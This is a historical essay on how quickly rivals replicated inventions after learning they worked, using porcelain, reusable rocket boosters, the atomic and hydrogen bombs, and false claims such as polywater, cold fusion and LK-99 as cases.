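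The best-known early attempt took place in Florence, where Francesco I de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany, paid for a workshop from about 1575. His potters made white, partly translucent ware with blue decoration, but many pieces warped or cracked in the kiln, and the workshop closed soon after Francesco died in 1587. About sixty pieces survive. In England, John Dwight patented a method for making porcelain in 1672 but made excellent stoneware instead. French workshops at Rouen and Saint-Cloud had more success later in the century with "soft-paste" porcelain, which fires at a lower temperature and scratches more easily. These partial solutions were good enough to sell, and may have delayed a full one by giving workshops less reason to look for new clays and build hotter kilns.

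European hard-paste porcelain came from Dresden, under Augustus the Strong, Elector of Saxony and King of Poland, who collected porcelain on a ruinous scale. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician and natural philosopher, had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses. Augustus also held in custody Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist who had claimed he could make gold. From about 1705 the two men worked on ceramics together, with help from Saxon mining and smelting experts. Notes dated 15 January 1708 record a test of seven recipes, clay alone or with different amounts of alabaster, and some samples came out white and translucent. Tschirnhaus died that October, and historians still argue about how much of the credit is his. Augustus founded the Meissen factory in 1710.

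The alabaster is good evidence that Böttger and Tschirnhaus had not learned the Chinese recipe. It did the same job as the rock that melts in Chinese porcelain but is a different mineral, which fits Kroeber's use of porcelain as an example of stimulus diffusion. As with Sequoyah's syllabary, seeing the finished product could have greatly accelerated the invention despite the very long lag. Without Chinese porcelain to imitate, it is hard to see why a Saxon court would have paid anyone to work out how to make a white translucent pot.

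Later porcelain makers started with better information, and their dates suggest that an experienced worker with the right clay helped more than a written description. In Vienna, Claudius du Paquier obtained a privilege to make porcelain in 1718 but succeeded only in 1719, within months of the arrival of Samuel Stölzel, a kiln master from Meissen. Du Paquier also imported Saxon clay. François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit in China, described the Chinese materials and process in letters of 1712 and 1722. His account was soon in print in France, but readers could not make much use of it until prospectors found kaolin near Limoges in the 1760s, about half a century later.

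### Reusable boosters

On 21 December 2015, SpaceX launched satellites into orbit on a Falcon 9 rocket and landed the first stage, or booster, upright near the launch site. Millions of people have since watched video of such landings. The next company to land the booster of an orbital rocket was Blue Origin, in November 2025, almost ten years later.

Blue Origin was working on rocket landings before SpaceX landed Falcon 9, so this lag doesn't measure how long it took to respond to the news. Jeff Bezos founded the company in 2000, and by 2014 it held a patent on landing boosters at sea. Its New Shepard rocket flew to space and landed on 23 November 2015 (Weitering, Howell and Malik, 2026, *On this day in space! Nov. 23, 2015*), four weeks before SpaceX's landing. Blue Origin could therefore learn little from Falcon 9 about whether a rocket can land upright.

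Blue Origin lacked an orbital rocket. New Shepard goes up and comes straight down, and reaching a height of 100 kilometres takes a speed of about 1.4 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second, which gives it about thirty times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. To reach orbit, Blue Origin needed a far larger vehicle with new engines. It announced that vehicle, New Glenn, in 2016 but did not fly it until January 2025. The booster was lost on that flight, but Blue Origin landed one on the second flight, ten months later.

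China first landed an orbital booster on 10 July 2026, when the Long March 10B's booster came down on a ship at sea during the rocket's maiden flight (Wall, 2026). According to an Ars Technica report reprinted by SoylentNews (2026), the rocket's maker, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), was the third enterprise in the world to recover an orbital booster. The fourth was LandSpace, a private company in Beijing, which landed its Zhuque-3 on legs in north-west China on 19 August.

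The starting dates of these projects are easy to get wrong. CASC's launcher academy announced the Long March 10B, a commercial version of the Long March 10, in December 2025 (Williams 2026, *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B*), only seven months before the landing. Most of the work must have been done before the announcement, because the 10B has the same booster as the Long March 10A, which the academy was already developing to launch crews. LandSpace was founded in 2015, soon after China opened the launch business to private investors. It reached orbit with a smaller rocket in July 2023, announced Zhuque-3 that November and flew short test hops in 2024. The first Zhuque-3 reached orbit on 2 December 2025, but its booster exploded near the landing pad.

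This failed attempt also shows that LandSpace was not reacting to Blue Origin. The Zhuque-3 booster was ready to fly less than three weeks after New Glenn's landing, which is too little time to build one. Blue Origin, CASC and LandSpace all succeeded within about nine months because they finished long projects at about the same time. A historian who knew only the dates of the landings could easily infer that each one influenced the next.

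SpaceX's influence is easier to see in its rivals' designs and funding. *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight* compares Zhuque-3 with Falcon 9. Both have landing legs and an expendable upper stage. Zhuque-3 is 66 metres tall, 4 metres shorter than Falcon 9, and burns methane instead of kerosene. The Long March 10B differs more from Falcon 9. Its booster has hooks that catch a net of cables stretched over a ship, so it doesn't need heavy landing legs. American export controls keep SpaceX from sharing its technology with Chinese companies, but anyone can see the legs, steering fins and engine burns on video. Rivals could therefore use these features as a guide, but they didn't have SpaceX's control software, engine designs or years of flight data.

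Falcon 9 also supplied strong evidence of demand. It flew 165 times in 2025, about as often as all other orbital rockets together. *China reports reusable rocket breakthrough as it vies to catch up* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a crowded field of Chinese companies racing to develop reusable rockets. CASC's own Long March 12A reached orbit in December 2025 but failed to land its booster, and companies including CAS Space and Deep Blue Aerospace are developing their own. The 2015 landing showed that a booster could come back, but it took years of further flights to show investors and governments that bringing it back was worth the expense.

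Reusing a booster is harder than landing one, and the followers are further behind in reuse. SpaceX first flew a used booster in March 2017. CASC planned to do so by the end of 2026. LandSpace said on 20 November 2026 that all nine engines from its recovered booster had passed ground tests (Global Times, *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*), but it had not yet reflown a booster.

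Some established companies chose not to build reusable boosters. Europe's Ariane 6 and the American Vulcan, which both first flew in 2024, discard their boosters, and their makers had settled the basic designs before Falcon 9 landed. If each booster can fly ten times, a launcher that flies ten times a year needs only one new booster a year, so the factory has very little work. A company in that position can know that boosters can land and still not know whether it should build one.

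### Why some took weeks and others centuries

The followers differed more in what they had than in what they heard.

| Follower | What it learned | What it already had | Method or artefact | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | A balloon had flown | Hydrogen, makers of gas-tight silk | Probably neither | 12 weeks |
| TRG and Bell Labs | Pink ruby works with a flashlamp | Laser theory, optics, staff and funding; ruby at Bell | Part of the method, and a misleading photograph | 3 to 4 weeks |
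| Böttger and Tschirnhaus | What porcelain looks like | Lenses and furnaces, Saxon clay, royal money | Finished pieces, but no recipe | Over 300 years from porcelain's arrival in Europe |
| Blue Origin | Little that it did not know | Money and a suborbital rocket that could land | No published method, but video of landings | Almost 10 years |
| LandSpace | Orbital boosters can land, and reuse pays | No orbital rocket until 2023 | No published method, but video of landings | 10 years and 8 months |

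Francesco de' Medici's potters could handle finished porcelain, so they had better information about it than Charles had about balloons, but they lacked the right recipe and a hot enough kiln. Charles lacked little except a reason to begin and funding. Nelson had to order a lamp and a power supply, both of which a Manhattan dealer could provide.

The slow cases look much faster if measured from when a well-funded team began work with suitable materials. Böttger and Tschirnhaus then took about three years, and LandSpace took a little under three from the announcement of Zhuque-3 to its landing. On this view, nearly all of the delay came from assembling the team, money and materials. But news of the invention may affect when that happens. Investors would have been much less willing to fund Zhuque-3 if Falcon 9 had never landed, and Augustus paid for porcelain research because he owned so much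 Chinese porcelain. Funding raised because of a demonstration is therefore part of its effect, unlike money already in place, which is a separate explanation for a short lag.

Explaining the differences this way risks being circular, because once a rival has succeeded, anything it had can be called essential. Rubber varnish, for example, looks decisive for Charles because his balloon flew. To test the explanation, a historian would have to record each rival's skills, materials and money before the outcome was known, and see whether the better-equipped ones succeeded sooner. The later porcelain makers come closest to such a test, because Paris had the description for decades without the clay, while Vienna succeeded when it had both clay and a trained worker.

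### Missing failures and missing dates

These cases are famous partly because somebody succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose forty workshops hear of a new device and each has a one in twenty chance of building its own within two months. On average two will succeed, and a historian who studies only those two will find that every rival succeeded within two months. The other thirty-eight may have given up or never tried, and few of them leave any evidence. The Medici potters are an exception because their patron was a grand duke and museums kept the pots.

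Even successful replications can go unrecorded for decades. In *More light on ruby laser's history*, Wuerker (2010) mentions in passing that he and others who knew Maiman had reproduced the laser independently. His letter appeared fifty years after the event and gives no date for the work. If successful replications in a well-documented field can surface that late, there were probably failed ones that nobody recorded, since a person who bought a flashlamp in August 1960 and got no laser beam had little reason to tell a physics magazine.

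Recent cases have the opposite problem, because slow followers have not had time to finish. No company had followed SpaceX in landing an orbital booster as of 2024, but three had by late 2026, with an average lag of a little over ten years. Each company that succeeds later will raise that average, and some of those now trying will never succeed. The average lag among successful followers therefore understates how long a typical rival takes, in both rocketry and ballooning.

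Even a complete list of followers would not show when each would have succeeded without the news. Javan's gas laser is a helpful case because his team began before Maiman's announcement and kept to their plan, but nobody can tell whether the news made them work faster. For Charles, the only comparison is Cavallo, who filled soap bubbles with hydrogen in 1782 but went no further. Cavallo might have tried varnished silk the following year or lost interest, and any estimate of how much the Montgolfiers sped up the hydrogen balloon depends on which we assume.

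## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

On 6 August 1945 the American government announced that it had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and the news reached every plausible rival within a day or so. People have claimed ever since that the bomb's only real secret was that it could be built. The records are far better than those for Charles's balloon, because they include secret recordings, intelligence files and official forecasts. They also show that the news was hardly ever the only information rivals had. Soviet agents had been passing on secret documents for years, and the War Department published a technical history of the project on 12 August.

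### The only secret

Before the atomic bomb was first demonstrated, some of its makers worried about what a demonstration would reveal. In June 1945, a Metallurgical Laboratory committee chaired by the physicist James Franck warned in its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), now known as the Franck Report, that the bomb could not remain a "secret weapon" for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) reprints, the committee predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

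Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the same laboratory's chemistry division, described a more drastic proposal in the University of Chicago Magazine that autumn. Some scientists had wanted the government never to explode a bomb, even as a test, so that other countries would assume the project had failed and not try to build their own. Hogness thought this impractical, partly because someone would have to account for the two billion dollars spent. He wrote that the greatest secret was out after Hiroshima.

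The Atomic Scientists of Chicago said in a statement quoted in Time's *International Heads Up* in October 1945 that the "greatest secret" had been that the bomb was possible. But they added that the War Department's history, known as the Smyth Report, had revealed "the most essential secret" by describing the path development had to take. They expected other countries to need two to five years. Their forecast therefore assumed that rivals had an outline of the method and also knew that a bomb was possible, which people miss when they quote only the first half of the statement.

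The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the strongest version of the claim and left out the Smyth Report. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compares science to code-breaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. He says a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. He gives no evidence for the figure and doesn't say what it is a percentage of. He also says that rivals would need only a few years, but he wrote this after the first Soviet test, so it was not a prediction.

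Many of the people who said there was no secret were campaigning against military control of research. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Wellerstein (2012) describes former bomb scientists arguing that secrecy could delay a rival only slightly and would seriously damage American science. Their campaign gave them a reason to stress what was already public, though that doesn't make their claim false. Hogness thought that industry would be a rival's bottleneck, and that giving it all the basic science might not bring its bomb forward by a single day. In his view, the news from Hiroshima mattered mainly because it would persuade governments to start building factories.

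### What the news did at Farm Hall

The British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones, to find out how far Germany's uranium project had got. The group included Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, and Otto Hahn, a chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission. They were there when they heard about Hiroshima. Unlike with the telescope, where nobody can say who heard what, there is a partial record of capable people learning that the bomb had been built without being told how.

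The German physicists at Farm Hall didn't at first believe the news of the atomic bomb. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reports that Heisenberg suggested some American dilettante had bluffed his own side. The official BBC announcement at nine o'clock convinced them, and they began at once to discuss how the Americans had obtained the material. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents and Images), Paul Harteck and Karl Wirtz propose methods of separating uranium isotopes that the Americans had used. The reported size of the workforce helped them, because some methods were practical only on an enormous scale.

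Later that night Hahn asked Heisenberg how much material a bomb needed. This depends on the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Heisenberg's rough argument gave a sphere 54 centimetres in radius, which he said would weigh about a ton. Both his physics and his arithmetic were wrong. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that such a sphere would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. Eight days later, on 14 August, he gave the other internees a lecture in which he put the radius at 6.2 centimetres.

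Historians disagree about what Heisenberg had understood before. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998) that Heisenberg misunderstood the problem from 1939 or 1940 and believed throughout the war that a bomb would take tons of material. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military*, reply that Rose misread a ratio in Heisenberg's wartime report on reactors. Rose thought it compared the neutrons escaping from the uranium with those produced inside it, but Heisenberg was comparing the escaping neutrons with those from a separate source. They think he could have worked out the right theory from results scattered through that report, and that he gave Hahn a simplified picture because Hahn was a chemist.

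Neither account fits everything Heisenberg said. Earlier that evening Hahn had reminded him that he used to speak of 50 kilograms, which is hard to reconcile with Rose's account. But a wish to keep things simple doesn't explain why Heisenberg gave a wrong answer to a plain question about quantity. He also told Hahn that he had "never worked it out" because he had not believed anyone could get the pure material. Bernstein and Cassidy accept this admission and find no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation earlier. Meyer and Schwarz agree that he had not developed a theory of the bomb during the war, so the dispute is about whether he could have.

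The news therefore seems to have led Heisenberg to do in eight days something he had not done in more than five years. It gave him a reason to do the calculation and a check on the result, since an aircraft had carried the bomb and it could not have weighed 13 tons. If Rose is right, the check was essential because it showed Heisenberg that his old idea was wrong, whereas Meyer and Schwarz's account implies that he mainly needed the reason. He had also had a week to read newspapers, and it is hard to say how much he learned from them.

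Even with a correct calculation, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. In June 1942 the project's scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that building one would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. They doubted the schedule much more than they doubted that a bomb was possible. At Farm Hall, Harteck said that Germany could never have spared 56,000 workers for the job, and Heisenberg said they would not have had the courage to ask for 120,000. Proof of success in 1942 might have changed what they asked for, but it could not have supplied the workers. The internees were also starting to agree on a flattering story that they had never wanted a bomb, so their remarks about motive are less reliable than Heisenberg's admission of ignorance.

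That evening he also wondered what Stalin was thinking. He told Hahn that the Russians had good physicists and could do it too, because there was "not much to it if you know the fission" and the hard part was separating isotopes.

### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet project was already more than two years old. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he inferred that the work had become secret. By then, spies in Britain had reported that British scientists thought a bomb feasible. The government ordered work on uranium to resume that September, and in 1943 it put Igor Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory. Kurchatov used the intelligence reports to direct the research. But his laboratory was still small in the spring of 1944, with fewer than a hundred staff.

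On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, a decree set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's security apparatus, to run the Soviet bomb project. The committee could command labour, materials and money on a scale that Kurchatov had never had. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance until the Americans used it. The decree is one of the clearest historical cases of redirection. The first Soviet test followed on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

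Yet Stalin already had some evidence that a bomb was feasible. His spies had told him that the Americans were spending heavily on one and were about to test it, and in July President Truman had mentioned to him a new weapon of unusual force. Beria had suspected that some of the intelligence was disinformation. Like Sarpi's newsletter about the spyglass, the reports had little effect on their own. Hiroshima confirmed them, and it also showed that a rival could destroy a city with a single bomb, which the Soviet Union had no way to counter. Stalin might have given the same order even if he had never doubted that the bomb would work, because its value was now obvious.

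### Spies, a published report and uranium

Soviet physicists had a great deal of help besides the news of the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The device they tested in 1949 was largely a copy, so it was not an independent discovery.

Historians' estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from about one to three years. Holloway thinks the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies a saving of about two or three years. Others put it at one or two, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two. Soviet physicists also worked on their own design, which provides a partial check on these figures. They tested it in September 1951, and it was smaller than their copy of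 the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful. They might have finished it sooner if they had not been busy with the copy, or later if copying had not taught them so much.

Advice about design speeds up a bomb project only if the design would otherwise have been finished last. If a team needs three years to design a bomb and four to make the material for it, cutting the design time to one year doesn't bring the test forward. Wellerstein warns on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the fame of the Los Alamos spies leads people to overrate that laboratory's importance compared with Oak Ridge, one of the huge sites that made the material. Information about producing uranium and plutonium may have helped the Soviets more than information about design, because production took up most of their effort.

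The Smyth Report left out a great deal, but readers could learn from it which approaches the Americans had tried and that several had worked. This would have been very useful to a government choosing where to put its factories, because narrowing the options can make a search worthwhile. A Russian translation appeared soon afterwards. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined it, concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the original in great detail. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he thought it very unlikely that the Soviets had missed the passages the Americans hoped nobody would notice, including one about trouble with the plutonium reactors.

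Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find out how much an outsider could work out from the Smyth Report. They had spent the war on radar and had no access to the bomb project's files. Using the report and pre-war papers, they wrote a book on nuclear energy that was ready for the publisher early in 1946. Wellerstein recounts the official alarm that followed. One chapter contained an idea about the bomb that the government kept secret until 1951. An official accused the group of having seen classified reports, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, insisted that the passage be removed.

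A naval officer who had worked at Los Alamos suspected that the Pennsylvania group had tested its guesses by talking with physicists from the project. If he was wrong, a few outsiders with no special expertise had got surprisingly far within months, using the news and an official outline. But they produced only a manuscript, and they could not have made the material for a bomb.

The Soviet Union's worst shortage was uranium. Groves had secretly arranged to control 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. They also prospected across Central Asia, and prisoners did much of the mining and building. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry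 slowed the project most.

The different kinds of help are easier to list than to add up.

| Source of help | What it gave the Soviet project | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|
| News of Hiroshima | Certainty that a bomb worked, and a political reason to build one quickly | No good estimate |
| Espionage | A design to copy, and information on production | About one to three years |
| Smyth Report | An outline of which approaches had worked | No good estimate |
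| German uranium | Material for the first reactors | About one year, according to Kurchatov |

These savings may overlap. A year saved on uranium and two on design might bring a test forward by three years, or by only one if the work went on in parallel. Holloway's estimate also assumes that Hiroshima still happened but the Soviets had no spies. Estimating the effect of the news would require the opposite assumption, that the Soviet government had the stolen documents but had never seen the bomb work. The small size of Kurchatov's wartime laboratory suggests that the government would then have moved slowly, perhaps for years, but by 1945 the war was ending and money would have become easier to find anyway.

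### Right dates for the wrong reasons

The scientists' forecasts look like good evidence for the claim that there was no other secret. The Franck Report predicted three or four years, which was nearly exact, and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago correctly predicted two to five. Groves estimated about ten years in September 1945, and by November he had told the Senate that a fully secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. When Truman announced the Soviet test a year later, he said his government had always taken the possibility into account (Truman Library, 1949).

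Gordin argues that the physicists' estimates were closer largely by luck. They thought the hard part was the physics, which Soviet scientists could certainly manage. Groves thought it was industry, and he correctly identified the obstacles that caused most of the delay. He did not foresee that Stalin would force an impoverished country to overcome them regardless of the human suffering. Hardly anyone's estimate allowed for the spies, although Groves knew more about them than most. A forecast that omits both the main obstacle and an important source of help can still give the right date, but its accuracy is then weak evidence for the theory behind it.

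Gordin adds that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Americans, who took about three and a half years. Every later country knew from the start that a bomb was possible. If that knowledge were half the answer, as Wiener thought, one might expect at least one of them to have been faster. The comparison is a little unfair, since no other country has had the Manhattan Project's combination of money, industry and scientists. Knowing that a bomb could be built may have made these countries start much earlier than they would have, without making the work any quicker.

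### A second weapon, with a better-kept secret

The hydrogen bomb is a second case in which to look for the effect, because its makers hid its method much better. It uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb alone. American physicists had thought about it since 1942 but did not find a workable approach until 1951. The Federation of American Scientists' review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy quotes a remark that "this time we have a real secret to protect".

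The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 and said very little about it. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document Ivy Mike Leak 1952* (2012), the government released information on the test only after nearly two years. President-elect Eisenhower was relieved that it had kept quiet, because he didn't want to tip off the Russians. But sailors who had watched the explosion wrote home about it. By the spring of 1954, an American test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and nobody could doubt that such a weapon worked.

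Four other countries followed.

| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb | Time since its own fission test | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
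| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

These dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion, but it could not be scaled up like the American one. The 1955 date is for the first Soviet bomb that could be scaled up. Britain's tests of May 1957 also used fusion but fell well short of their target yield, which British physicists reached that November.

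The Soviet lag was short, but a group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had started work in 1948, so the Soviet program was not simply a response to the American test. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog calls it "still quite murky" whether espionage gave the Soviets the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had attended a conference on the weapon at Los Alamos in 1946, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts, so he could report American thinking of that time. But the approach discussed there turned out to be a dead end, and he was in a British prison when the Americans found a better one.

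Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in 1990 that Soviet scientists had learned the secret from radioactive debris that drifted around the world after the 1952 test. If so, fallout was a form of artefact access that nobody could prevent. Veterans of the Soviet bomb programme denied it. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of the American bomb, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down a sink.

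News of what was feasible may have helped the Soviet team in another way. Early in 1954, around the time of the huge American test that spring, they found the approach used in their 1955 bomb. They already had a fusion weapon, and reports of the test would have shown them that a much better one was possible. But the dates are too close, and the recollections too vague, to show that the news came first.

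### Why France took so long

France knew as much about the hydrogen bomb's feasibility as Britain or China did, and it had tested a fission bomb four and a half years before China. It also had good physicists, working reactors and far more money per head than China. Yet it took eight and a half years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the United States took a little over seven without knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

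France was a capable rival, but knowing that a hydrogen bomb was feasible did not lead it to build one quickly. Part of the explanation is that it wasn't trying very hard. In the early 1960s its weapons laboratories were busy developing a fission bomb that an aircraft could carry, and few people worked on fusion. The plant that would supply highly enriched uranium was not finished until 1967. President de Gaulle became impatient in 1966 and demanded a test before he left office, and China's success in June 1967 annoyed him further. China had put theorists to work on the hydrogen bomb in about 1960, well before its first fission test, so the 32 months between that test and its hydrogen bomb test leave out several years of preparation.

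Low priority is a less convincing explanation for the last two years, when de Gaulle was pressing for results and the physicists still could not agree on an approach. In the best-known account, Pierre Billaud, who had helped to lead the weapons programme, says that his colleague Michel Carayol had the right idea in the spring of 1967 but could not persuade the others to take it seriously. Billaud says that in September William Cook, a senior British weapons scientist, indicated to a French military attaché in London which approach was correct. The laboratories then concentrated on it and had a successful test within a year.

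The importance of the British tip is still disputed. Other French participants have given more credit to Robert Dautray, a physicist brought in to direct the work that year, and Britain has never confirmed the story. It is plausible because the British government wanted French consent to join the European Economic Community, but that does not prove Britain gave the tip. Published accounts credit China's hydrogen bomb to a breakthrough by the theorist Yu Min and his colleagues in 1965. Soviet advisers had helped with China's fission programme but left by 1960, and there is no good evidence that they handed over a workable hydrogen bomb design.

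If Billaud is right, France already had the correct idea but didn't trust it. Everyone in the programme had known for 15 years that a hydrogen bomb could be built, and four countries had built one, but this hadn't helped the French choose among the possible methods. Cook's hint, as Billaud describes it, contained little technical detail, but it confirmed that one particular idea worked and settled the argument over methods within weeks.

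## False demonstrations: polywater, cold fusion and LK-99

Announcements of a working system that turn out to be wrong are unusually good evidence of how people respond to news of success. TRG built a ruby laser three weeks after Maiman's press conference, partly because it had already been working on lasers for more than a year. After a false report, by contrast, nobody can have been close to succeeding, so if hundreds of scientists soon take up the problem, the surge is a fairly clean measure of redirection. In the search model, the report raises *p* sharply while the true hazard rate stays at zero.

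This measure is imperfect because whatever led one group into a mistake may also have misled others before they heard of the first group's claim. This happened at least once, with cold fusion.

### Polywater

In 1962 the Soviet scientist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that water condensed in very narrow glass tubes behaved differently from ordinary water. He and Boris Derjaguin, who ran a surface physics laboratory in Moscow, described a thick liquid that boiled at about 300 °C and turned to a glass at about −50 °C. Short summaries appeared in English, but hardly anyone in the West reacted. After Derjaguin spoke about the liquid at a conference in Nottingham in 1966, a few British laboratories began to study it.

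In 1969 Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards and their colleagues measured which infrared wavelengths the liquid absorbed. The absorption pattern depends on the bonds between atoms, and the liquid's looked nothing like water's. They concluded that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, and the liquid became known as polywater.

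Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 55 publications on polywater in the seven years to 1968, another 55 in 1969 alone, and 261 in the next two years. No single discipline dominated. About a third of the papers in the main indexed journals were in general science journals such as *Nature*, and most of the rest were in physical chemistry, general chemistry and physics. In an earlier study of the same literature, *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature*, Ackermann found that self-citation had no significant effect on the literature's apparent impact.

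The central claim had been in print since 1962, but most people ignored it until American scientists confirmed it with a standard instrument in 1969. The confirmation made the claim more credible, but it was also in English and in *Science*, which far more people read than Soviet chemistry journals. That summer, the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that the Pentagon had hired a firm to help the United States overtake the Soviet Union in polywater research. There seems to be no reliable total for what governments and companies spent on this research.

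In *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992), Denis Rousseau, a chemist among the newcomers, describes how the surge ended. He and Sergio Porto wondered at first whether polywater might prolong life. Then they pointed a laser at a sample and it turned to black char, which water cannot do. Chemists at Bell Labs found that Rousseau's samples were up to 60 per cent sodium, with chlorine and sulphate as well. Believers accepted this but said their own samples were pure.

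Rousseau next made polywater from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms are deuterium, a form of hydrogen with about twice the usual mass. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the infrared pattern should have shifted if it came from water molecules, but it didn't change. He then tested sweat wrung from his T-shirt after a game of handball, and its pattern was strikingly like polywater's. The supposed polymer was organic contamination from the glass tubes.

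Rousseau writes that nearly all polywater research stopped after he published this result in January 1971. The number of publications fell more slowly, with 129 that year and 56 the next, partly because papers take months to reach print and partly because some explained what had gone wrong. Derjaguin conceded in August 1973 that impurities were responsible.

### Cold fusion

Atomic nuclei repel one another, so fusing them normally takes temperatures of about 100 million degrees. On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through a jar of heavy water using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium, and they claimed to get up to four and a half times as much energy out as they put in.

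Physicists and chemists in several countries tried to repeat the experiment before the details were available, and faxed one another scraps of information. On 10 April, 18 days after the press conference, a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons, which fusion should produce. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim three days later because its detector gave false readings when warm. A Stanford group also reported excess heat, but ordinary chemistry could explain an amount that small.

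Most attempts to reproduce cold fusion found nothing. At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead. In November a US Department of Energy panel concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. It opposed a special research programme but was open to modest support for focused experiments through the usual funding channels.

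Funding for cold fusion continued after many physicists had rejected it. The state of Utah put $4.5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which opened in August 1989 and ran out of funds in June 1991. Japan's trade ministry spent about $20 million between 1992 and 1997, and a Toyota laboratory in France spent about £12 million before it gave up in 1998. The institute said in September 1990 that 92 groups in ten countries had reported evidence of excess heat. When the Department of Energy held another review in 2004, the reviewers were about evenly divided on whether the experiments produced excess heat, but they recommended no federal programme.

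Ackermann gives yearly counts for both subjects, which are easiest to compare from the year each surge began.

| Year of the surge | Polywater publications | Cold fusion publications |
|---|---|---|
| First (1969; 1989) | 55 | 246 |
| Second | 132 | 320 |
| Third | 129 | 177 |
| Fourth | 56 | 96 |
| Fifth | 13 | 96 |
| Sixth | 5 | 65 |

Cold fusion papers peaked in 1990, after the department's panel had reported. Publication delays partly explain the late peak, but the mix of journals also changed. In the main indexed journals, papers in physics and general science fell from about 73 in 1989 to about 36 in 1990, while those in nuclear science and technology rose from 28 to 118. People from other fields may have come and gone quickly while a committed group stayed. Alternatively, the general journals may have stopped accepting favourable papers, which were then sent elsewhere.

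Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, was already working on fusion before the announcement, having built his first cell in about 1986. He learned what Pons and Fleischmann were doing in September 1988, when the Department of Energy asked him to review their grant proposal. Jones claimed to detect neutrons but no heat. The two teams agreed to submit papers on the same day, but Pons and Fleischmann held their press conference first. If cold fusion had been real, this would now be a famous case of multiple discovery. But Jones was a rare exception, and too few people were working on it independently to explain 246 publications in nine months.

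### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Every known one needs extreme cold or enormous pressure, and one that worked in ordinary conditions would be very valuable. On 22 July 2023, a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim in South Korea posted two preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed. The team claimed that a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducted at normal pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. They called it LK-99, after Lee and Kim's initials and the year the two began studying it.

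The LK-99 preprints included a recipe. A laboratory had to heat lead oxide with lead sulphate for 24 hours, heat copper with phosphorus for 48 hours, then grind the products together and heat them for another 5 to 20 hours. The ingredients were common, and the heating took less than four days in total. Other laboratories therefore learned the method along with the claim, whereas Pons and Fleischmann had left others to guess at much of their procedure.

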